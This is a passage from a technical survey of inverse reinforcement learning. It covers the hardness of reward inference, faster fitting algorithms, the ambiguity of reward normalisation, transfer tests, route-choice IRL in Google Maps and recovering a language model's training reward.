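| The rewards in region one | Nothing: the observer reads them off the demonstrations |
| The rewards in region two, knowing F | Computing time |
| The rewards in region two, not knowing how the regions are related | Missing information |
| The rewards in region two, after also watching the demonstrator there | Nothing: the observer reads them off the demonstrations |

An observer might still guess some of the actions in region two, because a one-way permutation only makes the whole string hard to recover. A 1989 theorem by Goldreich and Levin gives a stronger hardness result. Suppose that in each state of region two, the environment displays a randomly chosen subset of positions, and the rewarded action is 1 if θ has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Then no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the demonstrator's first choice there noticeably better than a coin toss.

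The difficulty of inference also depends on the form in which the observer must output the reward. Suppose region two has just one state, where the demonstrator submits a whole string and earns 1 if it equals θ. After watching region one, the observer can write a short program for this reward that computes F of the submitted string and returns 1 if the result matches the demonstrator's choices. The program is exactly right and runs quickly on any string. The observer has recovered the reward but still can't find the action that earns it, so the difficulty is now in planning rather than inference.

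All the hardness results in this section depend on P ≠ NP or something stronger. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms would exist for 3SAT and noisy parities, and no one-way permutation could exist. But P ≠ NP is not known to guarantee the kind of hardness cryptography needs, because it implies only that NP-hard problems are hard on some inputs, and cryptography needs problems that are hard on almost every randomly chosen input. The constructed example also relies on an unusual link between the two regions. It shows that a gap is possible under the cryptographic assumption, but gives no reason to expect one in a maze or a driving task.

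## Algorithms that reduce the cost of fitting a reward

A one-way permutation can make a reward impossible for any fast algorithm to recover, but most IRL programs are slow because they repeatedly solve nearly the same planning problem, each time for a slightly different reward. Most faster algorithms remove some of that repetition.

### A planning problem inside every step

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied when the manager of a bus fleet replaced engines, and fitted the manager's reward with the nested fixed point algorithm. In Kang's account, an outer loop searches over a few reward parameters. For each guess, an inner loop repeats the softmax version of value iteration until Q reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing. The outer loop then computes the probability of the recorded choices under that Q and moves to a better guess.

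The running time is the number of guesses, times the sweeps per guess, times the time per sweep. Cutting the error a thousandfold at a discount factor of 0.99 takes 688 sweeps per guess, so 100 guesses take 68,800 sweeps. Each sweep covers every state, and a grid with 20 points per variable has 8,000 states for three variables and 64 million for six. In 2012, Su and Judd removed the nesting by searching for the reward and the value function together, with the Bellman equation (the formula that defines Q) as a constraint. Their method still needs the transition probabilities.

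Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, has the same two loops. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the outer loop adjusts the weights in the direction

(the demonstrator's feature counts) − (the feature counts predicted under the current reward)

A feature count is the total amount of a feature that an agent collects along its path. For other rewards, such as neural networks, *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) gives the general form of the update, which raises the reward where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the learner goes.

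Suppose the only feature in the two-state example is being in state B, with weight θ. The demonstrator spends 80% of the time there.

| θ | Predicted share of time in B | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +30 points |
| 1 | 71% | +9 points |
| 1.54 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 86% | −6 points |

The observed count needs computing only once, but the predicted count depends on θ, so each new θ means solving the planning problem again. This is quick with two states, while for a simulated robot each solution requires a full reinforcement learning run.

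### Estimating the choices first

Hotz and Miller found a way round the inner loop in 1993. The demonstrator has already solved the planning problem, and the solution shows in its choices. At a temperature of 1, their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state from the records.
2. Take logarithms to get the differences between Q-values within each state.
3. Pick an anchor action whose reward is known, say zero, and solve V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + γ E[V(s′)], where s′ is the state that follows the anchor.
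4. Add log π(a | s) to V(s) to get each Q-value, then subtract the discounted value of the next state to get the reward.

The equation in step 3 is linear and contains no unknown reward, so the observer solves it only once. In the two-state example with "stay" as the anchor, the equation for state A is V(A) = 1.609 + 0.9 V(A), which gives V(A) = 16.09. The equation for state B gives V(B) = 2.23. Step 4 then gives a reward of 13.86 for moving from A to B, the same value this anchor gave earlier.

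In a large environment, the observer can estimate V by simulating an agent that always takes the anchor action. The simulation needs transition probabilities, which Kang points out are hard to estimate when a state has many variables. Without strong assumptions about their form, the error shrinks only as N^(−c/d) for N records and d variables, where c depends on how smooth the probabilities are, so halving the error takes 2^(d/c) times as much data. Rust's method needs computing time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, while Hotz and Miller's method can instead need data that grows exponentially.

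In 2019, Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed two methods that use the recorded next states directly instead of transition probabilities. One of them can fail badly even on a trivial problem. In Kang's example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero. The program represents the values of the two states as θ and 2θ, so the right answer is θ = 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, each record from state 1 pulls that state's value from θ towards 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ. If 99% of the records come from state 1, the algorithm makes θ grow without limit unless it starts at exactly zero, even though the data completely determine the answer.

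### Restarting from demonstrated states

In machine-learning versions of IRL, a learner often finds out by trial and error which behaviour a proposed reward favours. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes these methods as a game between two players. One picks the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms the learner by the most, and the other, the learner, looks for a policy that does well under that reward. The aim is a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator whatever the true reward is, but the methods don't guarantee recovering that reward.

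Swamy and colleagues' worst case for standard IRL is a tree with T steps. At each step, each of |A| actions leads down a different branch, and the demonstrator always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere, so a learner that can find the rewarded leaf only by visiting it may have to try them all. They prove that standard IRL needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to get within half of the best possible score. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has more than a million leaves.

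The demonstrations contain all the information needed, since they show the demonstrator going left. The inner loop takes exponential time because it starts each search from scratch and ignores the demonstrations, not because the problem is intrinsically hard.

Swamy and colleagues instead restart the learner from states that the demonstrator visited. Their first algorithm, MMDP, works backwards. It places the learner at the last demonstrated state, chooses the last action, holds that choice fixed, and moves one step earlier. In the 20-step tree, trying both actions at each demonstrated state and playing on to the end takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 moves. A second algorithm, NRMM, restarts at a random time and learns one policy for all steps. For both, the number of interactions per iteration is at most of order

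log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε²

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of policies and rewards under consideration, ε is the error allowed in that iteration, and δ is the chance of failure. MMDP needs T iterations. NRMM runs until its average error is small enough.

### Compounding errors

A policy trained with restarts can have a low training error and still perform badly. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a learned policy has a 10% chance of walking off a cliff at the first step, after which it loses a point at every step. It makes no other mistakes. Only one restart in 100 begins at the first step, so the average training error per step is 0.001. But every real run begins there, so the policy loses about 10 points per run on average.

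In general the loss can reach ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average training error, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. The polynomial guarantee is therefore weaker than it looks, because ε must be about 1/(2T²) to guarantee a final loss below 0.5. With that ε, and ignoring constants, MMDP's total bound for the two-action tree with a 1% chance of failure drops below the number of leaves only when the task has nearly 60 steps. The figure of 420 moves better reflects what happens in that tree.

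Behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's action in each state, has the same worst case and needs no interactions. MMDP can do better because its trial runs show the effect of its own later mistakes. In one example, the demonstrator walks along the middle of three rows, and only the bottom row is bad. If the policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, MMDP learns to move up first, while behavioural cloning goes straight ahead and sometimes ends up in the bottom row.

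FILTER, the practical version, restarts the learner from a demonstrated state with probability α and otherwise from the ordinary start. Its loss is at most the smaller of ε̄T² and ε̄_RL T, where ε̄_RL is the error measured from ordinary starts. Swamy and colleagues could not prove much more, because a small error on the mixture of starts does not guarantee a small error on either kind of start.

The experiments with FILTER used five simulated control tasks, including two versions of a large maze, with 25 demonstrations per task. In the locomotion tasks, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's own, which makes pure copying unreliable. Over ten runs per task, FILTER found good policies on four of the five tasks with far fewer interactions than a strengthened version of a standard adversarial method. Restarting half the time worked best for locomotion, and restarting every time worked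 best in the mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the goal.

These results concern the number of interactions, not computing time. Exponentially many interactions take exponential time, but an algorithm that needs few interactions may still require a lot of computation. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies, so a class of 2⁵⁰ policies adds about 35 to it. One set of trials can score all of those policies, but finding the best one may require searching through them, and the theorems do not bound how long that takes.

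Restarts also require a simulator that can begin in any state. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which can't be started halfway through the flip. They instead use planning methods designed for fixed datasets. These methods assign low values to actions that the data don't cover. In the tree, "right" never appears in the demonstrations, so the learner goes left without searching.

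Wu and Choudhury's simpler method adds the demonstrator's records to the memory the inner loop learns from, and uses the demonstrator's next action when estimating values. On four simulated robots, their learner reached 70% of the demonstrator's performance between 2.1 and 18 times faster. Wu and colleagues note that adding the records doesn't solve the tree problem, because an ordinary learner still has to try the other paths to find out that they are worthless.

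### One loop instead of two

An algorithm can update the reward before the inner loop finishes. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, improve the policy by one step, adjust the reward by one step, and repeat. They prove that this converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit, and bound how long it takes. For linear rewards, the solution matches that of maximum-entropy IRL. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees to neural-network rewards if the network is wide enough.

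Zeng's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Human and AI Systems* (2025), adapts the approach to observers who cannot interact with the environment by first fitting a model of the environment to recorded transitions. Kang objects that this version depends on accurate transition estimates, as Hotz and Miller's does, and that it brings back the nested loops. Kang's alternative, GLADIUS, fits Q directly, with one term for the observed choices and another for the Bellman equation at the anchor action. A separate regression estimates the value of what follows, so GLADIUS needs no transition model. Its convergence proof requires further conditions on the networks.

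### Classification and a few regressions

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, reduce the whole problem to standard statistical tasks. They start from log π(a | s), the reward that fits any softmax demonstrator with future values of zero, and look for the potential shaping that makes it satisfy a chosen normalisation.

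A normalisation here consists of a reference distribution μ over the actions in each state and a number g(s). It requires the average reward under μ to equal g(s). Putting all of μ on one action gives the usual anchor. Spreading it evenly, with g = 0, makes the rewards in each state average zero. The method, GenPQR, then has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
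2. Choose μ and g.
3. Solve Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ comes from μ.
4. Set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (the average of Q in s under μ) + g(s).

This Q is an auxiliary function and generally differs from the demonstrator's own. The equation is linear because the policy μ is fixed rather than optimized. The program starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats with the new Q. Each round is ordinary supervised learning, and each additional round multiplies the error from stopping early by about γ.

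In the two-state example with an even μ and g = 0, the log-probabilities in each state average −0.916, so the average Q is −0.916 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −9.16. Step 4 gives a reward of 0.69 for each action that leads to B and −0.69 for each action that leads to A.

### How accurate the normalised reward is

van der Laan and colleagues bound the error in the reward by the error in Q plus a multiple of the error in the log-probabilities. The multiple depends on the discount factor and on how often the demonstrator takes the actions that μ uses. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the data cover the states perfectly. With an anchor that the demonstrator takes 25% of the time, the multiple is 38. With one that it takes 1% of the time, it is 910. A rarely chosen anchor is therefore a poor basis for estimation even if its reward is known exactly.

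When regression supplies Q, the total error is at most of order

(coverage factor)/(1 − γ) × [approximation error + √(d_F/n) + √(d_U/(p n))]

up to logarithms. Here n is the number of records, d_F and d_U measure the complexity of the regression and classification models, and p is the smallest probability of any action. More data shrinks the last two terms. The approximation error stays, because it reflects how poorly the regression model can represent the Q-functions in step 3. If p falls from 10% to 0.1%, the last term grows tenfold, so demonstrators who almost never err are difficult here as well.

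The experiments used simulated environments with five continuous state variables and an anchor action whose true reward was zero. They mainly compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues that learns a key part of its solution only from records of the anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, DeepPQR's mean squared error was 2.60 and GenPQR's was 0.91. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. GenPQR took about 30% less time in both cases. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 and anchor records became scarce, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

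A further experiment with 1,000 trajectories separates fitting behaviour from recovering the reward:

| Reward estimate | Source of the policy | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPQR | Behavioural cloning | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR | Adversarial IRL | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | Adversarial IRL | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial IRL's own reward | Adversarial IRL | 2.17 | −0.01 |
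| Logarithm of the policy | Adversarial IRL | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The methods in the last four rows use the same policy, so they predict the demonstrator's choices equally well, but their errors differ more than fivefold. GenPQR and DeepPQR did better partly because van der Laan and colleagues gave them the anchor's true reward, which was zero. If the anchor's true reward had varied from state to state, both methods would have converged just as quickly, but to the wrong reward.

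### Rewards selected by default

An algorithm with no stated normalisation still returns one reward, which depends on design choices such as the starting point. When the reward is a table with one entry per state and action, the maximum-entropy gradient is the difference between two sets of discounted visit counts. Both sets obey the same transition probabilities and starting distribution, so the gradient is orthogonal to every potential shaping. Gradient steps therefore leave the part of the reward that the data don't determine at its initial value.

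The table shows where exact gradient fitting ends up in the two-state example from two starting rewards, next to two of GenPQR's normalised rewards.

| Immediate reward | Start at zero everywhere | Start at −9, 0, 1, 10 | "Stay" earns zero | Rewards average zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch | 0.04 | −8.96 | 13.86 | 0.69 |
| A, stay | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.69 |
| B, stay | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.69 |
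| B, switch | −0.04 | 9.96 | −13.86 | −0.69 |

All four columns predict the observed 80% and 20% exactly. Starting at zero amounts to preferring the smallest reward that fits, and nothing in the behaviour supports that preference. Cao and colleagues' fitting program had the same problem when it got the reward wrong from six random starts.

Regularisation, a penalty that favours simple or small solutions, can also determine which reward is selected. IQ-Learn, a popular method by Garg and colleagues (2021), avoids the inner loop by fitting Q and computing the reward from it. Kang shows that the part of its objective that fits behaviour has the same value for every shaped version of a reward, so only a penalty on large rewards distinguishes them. As this penalty becomes very weak, IQ-Learn selects the same reward as the least-squares rule that Belomestny and colleagues explicitly adopt as a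 convention.

Adversarial IRL builds into its network the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. The network splits a learned score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang proves that this split recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the assumption holds, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact solution. Without the restriction to states, infinitely many splits fit. The related method GAIL trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Once the imitation is perfect, the classifier outputs one half everywhere, so it contains no information about the reward.

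*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) shows that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how hard they are to plan with. On a 5-by-5 grid, a standard learning algorithm found the best policy faster with a shaped version of the original reward, and got stuck when given a reward from maximum-entropy IRL. The shaping formula used the optimal values, which an observer wouldn't have in advance, so it doesn't yet speed up IRL. An observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can sensibly choose the reward that is easiest to plan with, but that choice is not evidence of what the demonstrator wants.

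It is useful to keep the normalisation separate from the fitting and to state which one was used. With GenPQR, changing the normalisation means repeating only the regressions, so an observer can compute the reward under several normalisations and keep the conclusions that hold under all of them. Comparisons between policies from the same starting state always hold if the environment and discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this, and Magnac and Thesmar found it for pairs of plans. In the table, heading for B is better than choosing at random by the same amount in all four columns. Whether leaving B is rewarding depends on the column, and a faster algorithm can't determine which column is right.

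Outside data can let the observer estimate the normalisation instead of assuming it. Van der Laan and colleagues simulated a second dataset that recorded states and average outcomes but not actions, much as hospital records might show how patients fared under standard care. The observer estimates g(s), and so the normalisation, from the average outcome in each state. With 20 actions, 2,500 demonstrations and 100 outcome trajectories, the error was 0.45, about the same as with a correct anchor. With 5,000 outcome trajectories, it fell to 0.21. With real hospital records, this would work only if the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve.

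## Experiments and deployed systems: does fitting behaviour recover a usable reward?

Methods that predict a demonstrator's choices equally well can return very different rewards, so a good fit is weak evidence about the reward. In a stricter test, experimenters choose a true reward, train a demonstrator on it and give the demonstrations to an IRL method. They then change the environment's transition probabilities, train a new agent on the learned reward and score that agent by the true reward.

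### Adversarial IRL in mazes and on a walking robot

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran an early and influential version of this test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested two versions of adversarial IRL (AIRL), which splits a learned score into a reward and a shaping term. The reward could depend on the state and action in one version, but only on the state in the other.

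The smallest environments had 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant. The other version returned a shaped reward, which in theory equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. When Fu and colleagues changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but an agent trained on the shaped reward did only slightly better than random.

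Failed optimisation probably did not cause that gap, because planning is exact in an environment this small and the two versions differed only in what the reward could depend on. The state-only assumption supplied information that the demonstrations lacked. The result also goes further than the proof behind AIRL, which covers only deterministic transitions. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries* explains that AIRL's score depends on the next state the agent reaches, although the quantity it has to match does not depend on that state.

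Fu and colleagues then moved to continuous control. In one task, an agent learned to get past a wall through a gap on the left, and the test moved the gap to the right. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. In the other task, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then had to move with two shrunken, disabled front legs. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reuses the task, reports that the disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move. The table gives average scores for the ant. Its two columns come from different versions of the task, so scores can be compared only within a column.

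| Method | Imitating the ordinary ant | Moving with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, which copies behaviour | 1,358.7 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial IRL method | 460.6 | −44.8 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 1,089.3 | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | 1,537.9 | 315.5 |

GAIL imitated better than AIRL but failed completely after the change. Its result in the last column is for a copied policy, so it isn't evidence about a learned reward. AIRL's ant turned round and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it earned only 41% of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. The learned reward may have been inaccurate, or accurate but harder to train on, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

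Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. Choosing between them by imitation quality would therefore favour the unrestricted reward, which has no guarantee of transfer.

### Later transfer tests

*f-IRL* (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with 16 demonstrations. Its own method produced an ant that crawled forward using the disabled legs as supports, but its run of AIRL scored lower than the published result. The environment was the same, so the shortfall suggests that AIRL is difficult to train, but this isn't conclusive because the demonstrations came from a newly trained demonstrator. *OPIRL* (2021) ran tests on a maze with a moved wall and on altered ants, using five random seeds, and found that the other IRL methods it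 tried were not close to optimal once the structure of the environment changed.

Each of these experiments learns from one environment and relies on an assumption about the reward to make it transfer. The alternative is to learn from several environments, but *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that passing the rank test is not enough if the environments are too similar. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm for choosing the environments, for softmax demonstrators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. It measures failure by the largest loss, over the available environments, from using the learned reward instead of the true one.

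The algorithm first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how sensitive the demonstrator's policy in each environment is to changes in the weights, and compares this with the information already collected. Suppose the observer has 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. Environment X would add 50 units about the first weight and 0.1 about the second, while environment Y would add 5 and 2. X offers more information in total, but the algorithm picks Y because it would triple the observer's information about the second weight.

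After n rounds, the upper bound on the loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments are available. An environment outside this set may have an additional loss that more demonstrations cannot remove. In experiments comparing it with imitation learning, other IRL methods and an earlier environment-design method, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations.

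This approach distinguishes missing information, where changing the weights affects no available policy, from scarce data, where changing them has only a small effect. Failed optimisation is less of a concern because the algorithm uses a version of the convex min-max method. However, the comparison varies the amount of data but not the amount of computing.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Computing was the main obstacle for Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They had 110 million training trips, but their road network had about 200 million states, and its features would not fit in a processor's fast memory. They made the problem manageable in three ways:

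1. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel.
2. They merged road segments that had only one exit and split the busiest junctions. In a test region, this made training 2.7 times faster without reducing accuracy.
3. They replaced most of the expensive softmax planning with a standard shortest-path search.

The third change is an algorithm called RHIP. It treats drivers as softmax planners for the next H road segments and assumes they follow the single best route after that. Accuracy was highest at H = 10. Maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the softmax all the way to the destination, was no more accurate, and RHIP trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers consider many routes nearby and approximate beyond that.

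Training the final global model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over many graphics processors. The top route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6% of car trips, up from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested in nine metropolitan areas, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

The choice of algorithm contributed little to these gains. The table shows exact matches for car trips in the nine areas.

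| Reward model | Maximum-entropy IRL | Bayesian IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 46.2% | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a parameter for every road segment | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.3% |

The parameters for individual road segments account for most of the improvement, and they don't necessarily represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which corrected the error and improved the route but isn't evidence that drivers prefer that road. The regional models also predicted badly outside their own regions, which could be due to regional differences in either preferences or map errors.

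Even perfect route prediction would leave the reward ambiguous. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every segment leading into a district and subtracting 0.1 from every segment leading out changes the total by the same amount for all routes between the same two points. The two rewards therefore cannot be told apart from any number of trips. They can still differ in how they rank destinations, such as whether a driver would rather shop inside the district or outside it. Barnes and colleagues require rewards to be zero or negative, which limits such changes but does not rule them out.

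This ambiguity is harmless for navigation because it changes the total for every route to a given destination by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which route is best, even after a road closes. Learning a reward also has a practical advantage over learning a policy, because the system can store one number per road segment and use it for every destination, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each one.

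The study can show whether more computing improves route prediction, but not whether the learned reward is right, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward.

### Predicting responses to a new policy

Economists want to recover the reward so that they can answer questions that past behaviour can't answer directly. For example, Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a very different rate from earlier changes. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rolland and colleagues give a similar example from finance, where the effect of a tax on trades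 depends on how much investors value trading.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the policy changes. In the two-state example, suppose a subsidy adds 1 to the reward for staying in A. The rewards with v(B) = 0, 10 and −10 all predict that the chance of switching from A falls from 80% to 51%, because they still differ only by potential shaping after the subsidy is added. If the policy instead makes "switch" fail half the time, their predictions differ, as before. Predicting the subsidy's effect does require knowing how much reward a unit of money is worth.

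Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming the payoff of one option, called the anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading fiction in instalments, which assumed that the option to stop reading had a payoff of zero.

The best evidence for such models comes from field experiments in which researchers estimate the model from the control group alone and use it to predict how the treated group will behave. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which this worked, by Lee and colleagues and by Todd and Wolpin (2006). Such a success supports the prediction but doesn't single out one reward. In the two-state example, a subsidy experiment would confirm all three rewards. A failed prediction is also hard to diagnose, because the anchor, the behavioural model or the numerical solution could be wrong.

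Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed transport models of route and activity choice and found little evidence from interventions or from transfer between road networks. They argue that predicting unseen trips on the same network supports only claims about prediction. Claims about preferences need evidence from interventions or from simulated data with known preferences. Even with an accurate reward, predicting the effect of a toll requires a model of how drivers affect one another, because the toll also changes congestion.

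### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Developers often fine-tune language models to score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on human judgements of responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tried to recover that reward from the outputs of a model before and after this training. If the training is optimal and includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, then for each prompt x and response y

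R(x, y) = β log(probability after training ÷ probability before) + f(x)

where f(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Calculating f(x) would mean summing over every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by giving a reward network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and teaching it to pick out the first. Adding f(x) to all five scores doesn't change which is highest or by how much, so the method never has to calculate it.

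Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model with five known reward models. The recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and ranked pairs of responses in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. The researchers then trained the original model again using the recovered reward. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the retrained model's responses won 46% to 49% of the time against those of the model trained on the true reward, where 50% would mean no preference.

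Here too, good behaviour doesn't show that the reward is right. DPO, which trains the model without a separate reward network, matched the target behaviour slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. The correlations with the known rewards are stronger evidence that the reward is right.

Because f(x) is arbitrary, the recovered reward can only compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose it gives two answers to a medical question scores of 2 and 1, and two answers to a coding question scores of 5 and 3. Adding 10 to both medical scores would fit the training data equally well. An auditor can conclude that the first medical answer beats the second by 1, but not that the coding answers have a higher reward than the medical ones. Correlations and "top 10%" lists that mix prompts also depend partly on the choice of f(x). If the auditor doesn't know β, the gap of 1 has no fixed unit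 either.

Beigi and colleagues also found that increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of responses raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and increasing the network from 24 million to 98 million parameters raised it from 0.78 to 0.89. Doubling either one beyond that made no difference. They suggest that the information in the responses had become the limit. But they increased each quantity while holding the other fixed, so a larger network might still have helped with more data. Network size also differs from computing time, because a small network can fail however long it trains.

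### Acting when several rewards remain

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward compatible with the data and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no reason to trust the resulting decision and no estimate of how bad it might be. They propose choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards, and they call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use.

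For example, suppose a machine has to make one last choice in state A on the demonstrator's behalf, and the only candidate rewards are the three from the two-state example. The table shows how much each choice would lose compared with the better one.

| Choice | Loss if v(B) = 0 | Loss if v(B) = 10 | Loss if v(B) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Stay | 1.4 | 0 | 10.4 |

Switching has the smaller worst loss, 7.6 against 10.4. Randomising, with a 58% chance of switching, reduces the worst expected loss to 4.4, which is the uninformativeness in this case. The method works only if rewards are bounded, because otherwise v(B) could be any number and the worst loss would be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

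They also give an efficient algorithm for estimating how much better one policy is than another. The best robust estimate is the midpoint of the range of possible differences. If the difference ranges from 2 to 6 across the compatible rewards, the estimate is 4, with an error of at most 2.

Averaging over the compatible rewards is less cautious and needs a probability for each. With equal probabilities, switching loses 2.5 on average and staying loses 3.9. If v(B) = 10 has a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, staying is better. Bayesian IRL starts with such probabilities and updates them as demonstrations arrive, but the updates never change the relative probabilities of rewards that predict the same behaviour. Even with unlimited data, the choice here would depend on the observer's initial probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli prefer the worst case because they have no such probabilities.

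The safest option is to answer only questions on which all compatible rewards agree, such as the effect of the subsidy. The uninformativeness is then zero, and the observer doesn't need to choose a reward. However, compatible rewards disagree on many of the questions people most want answered.

### Varying data and computing separately

None of these studies varies data and computing time together while measuring the recovered reward's error against a known one. Such an experiment could use a simulated environment of a few hundred states, a chosen reward and a softmax demonstrator. The experimenter would fit rewards to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 trajectories, and to the exact policy. For each amount of data, separate runs of the fitting program would stop after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, and one further run would continue until a check confirmed that it had reached the best fit.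 These runs should all use the same trajectories, so that any difference between them is due to computing time alone.

The outcome to measure is the loss in a changed environment, with exact planning there so that the test doesn't add errors of its own. Let E(N, C) be that loss with N trajectories and a computing budget C, and let ∞ stand for the exact policy or the confirmed best fit. Then

E(N, C) = E(∞, ∞) + [E(N, ∞) − E(∞, ∞)] + [E(N, C) − E(N, ∞)]

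The first term is due to missing information, the second to limited data and the third to limited computing. Suppose the loss is 0.50 in an ordinary run, 0.45 when the program reaches the best fit to the same trajectories, and 0.30 when it also has the exact policy. Limited computing then accounts for 0.05 of the loss, limited data for 0.15 and missing information for 0.30. The third term can be negative, because stopping early sometimes prevents a program from fitting noise.

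A single fit can understate the first term, because a program with the exact policy may happen to return a compatible reward that transfers well. The experimenter should repeat the fit from many starting rewards and report the range of losses. As a further check, the experimenter can add demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment. If missing information caused the remaining loss, that loss should then fall to nearly zero.

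Researchers could run the full design on the roads of one small town by choosing a reward, simulating the trips and seeing which of the three terms is largest. The design isn't feasible on Google's road network, because the true reward is unknown and confirming the best fit would take too much computation.
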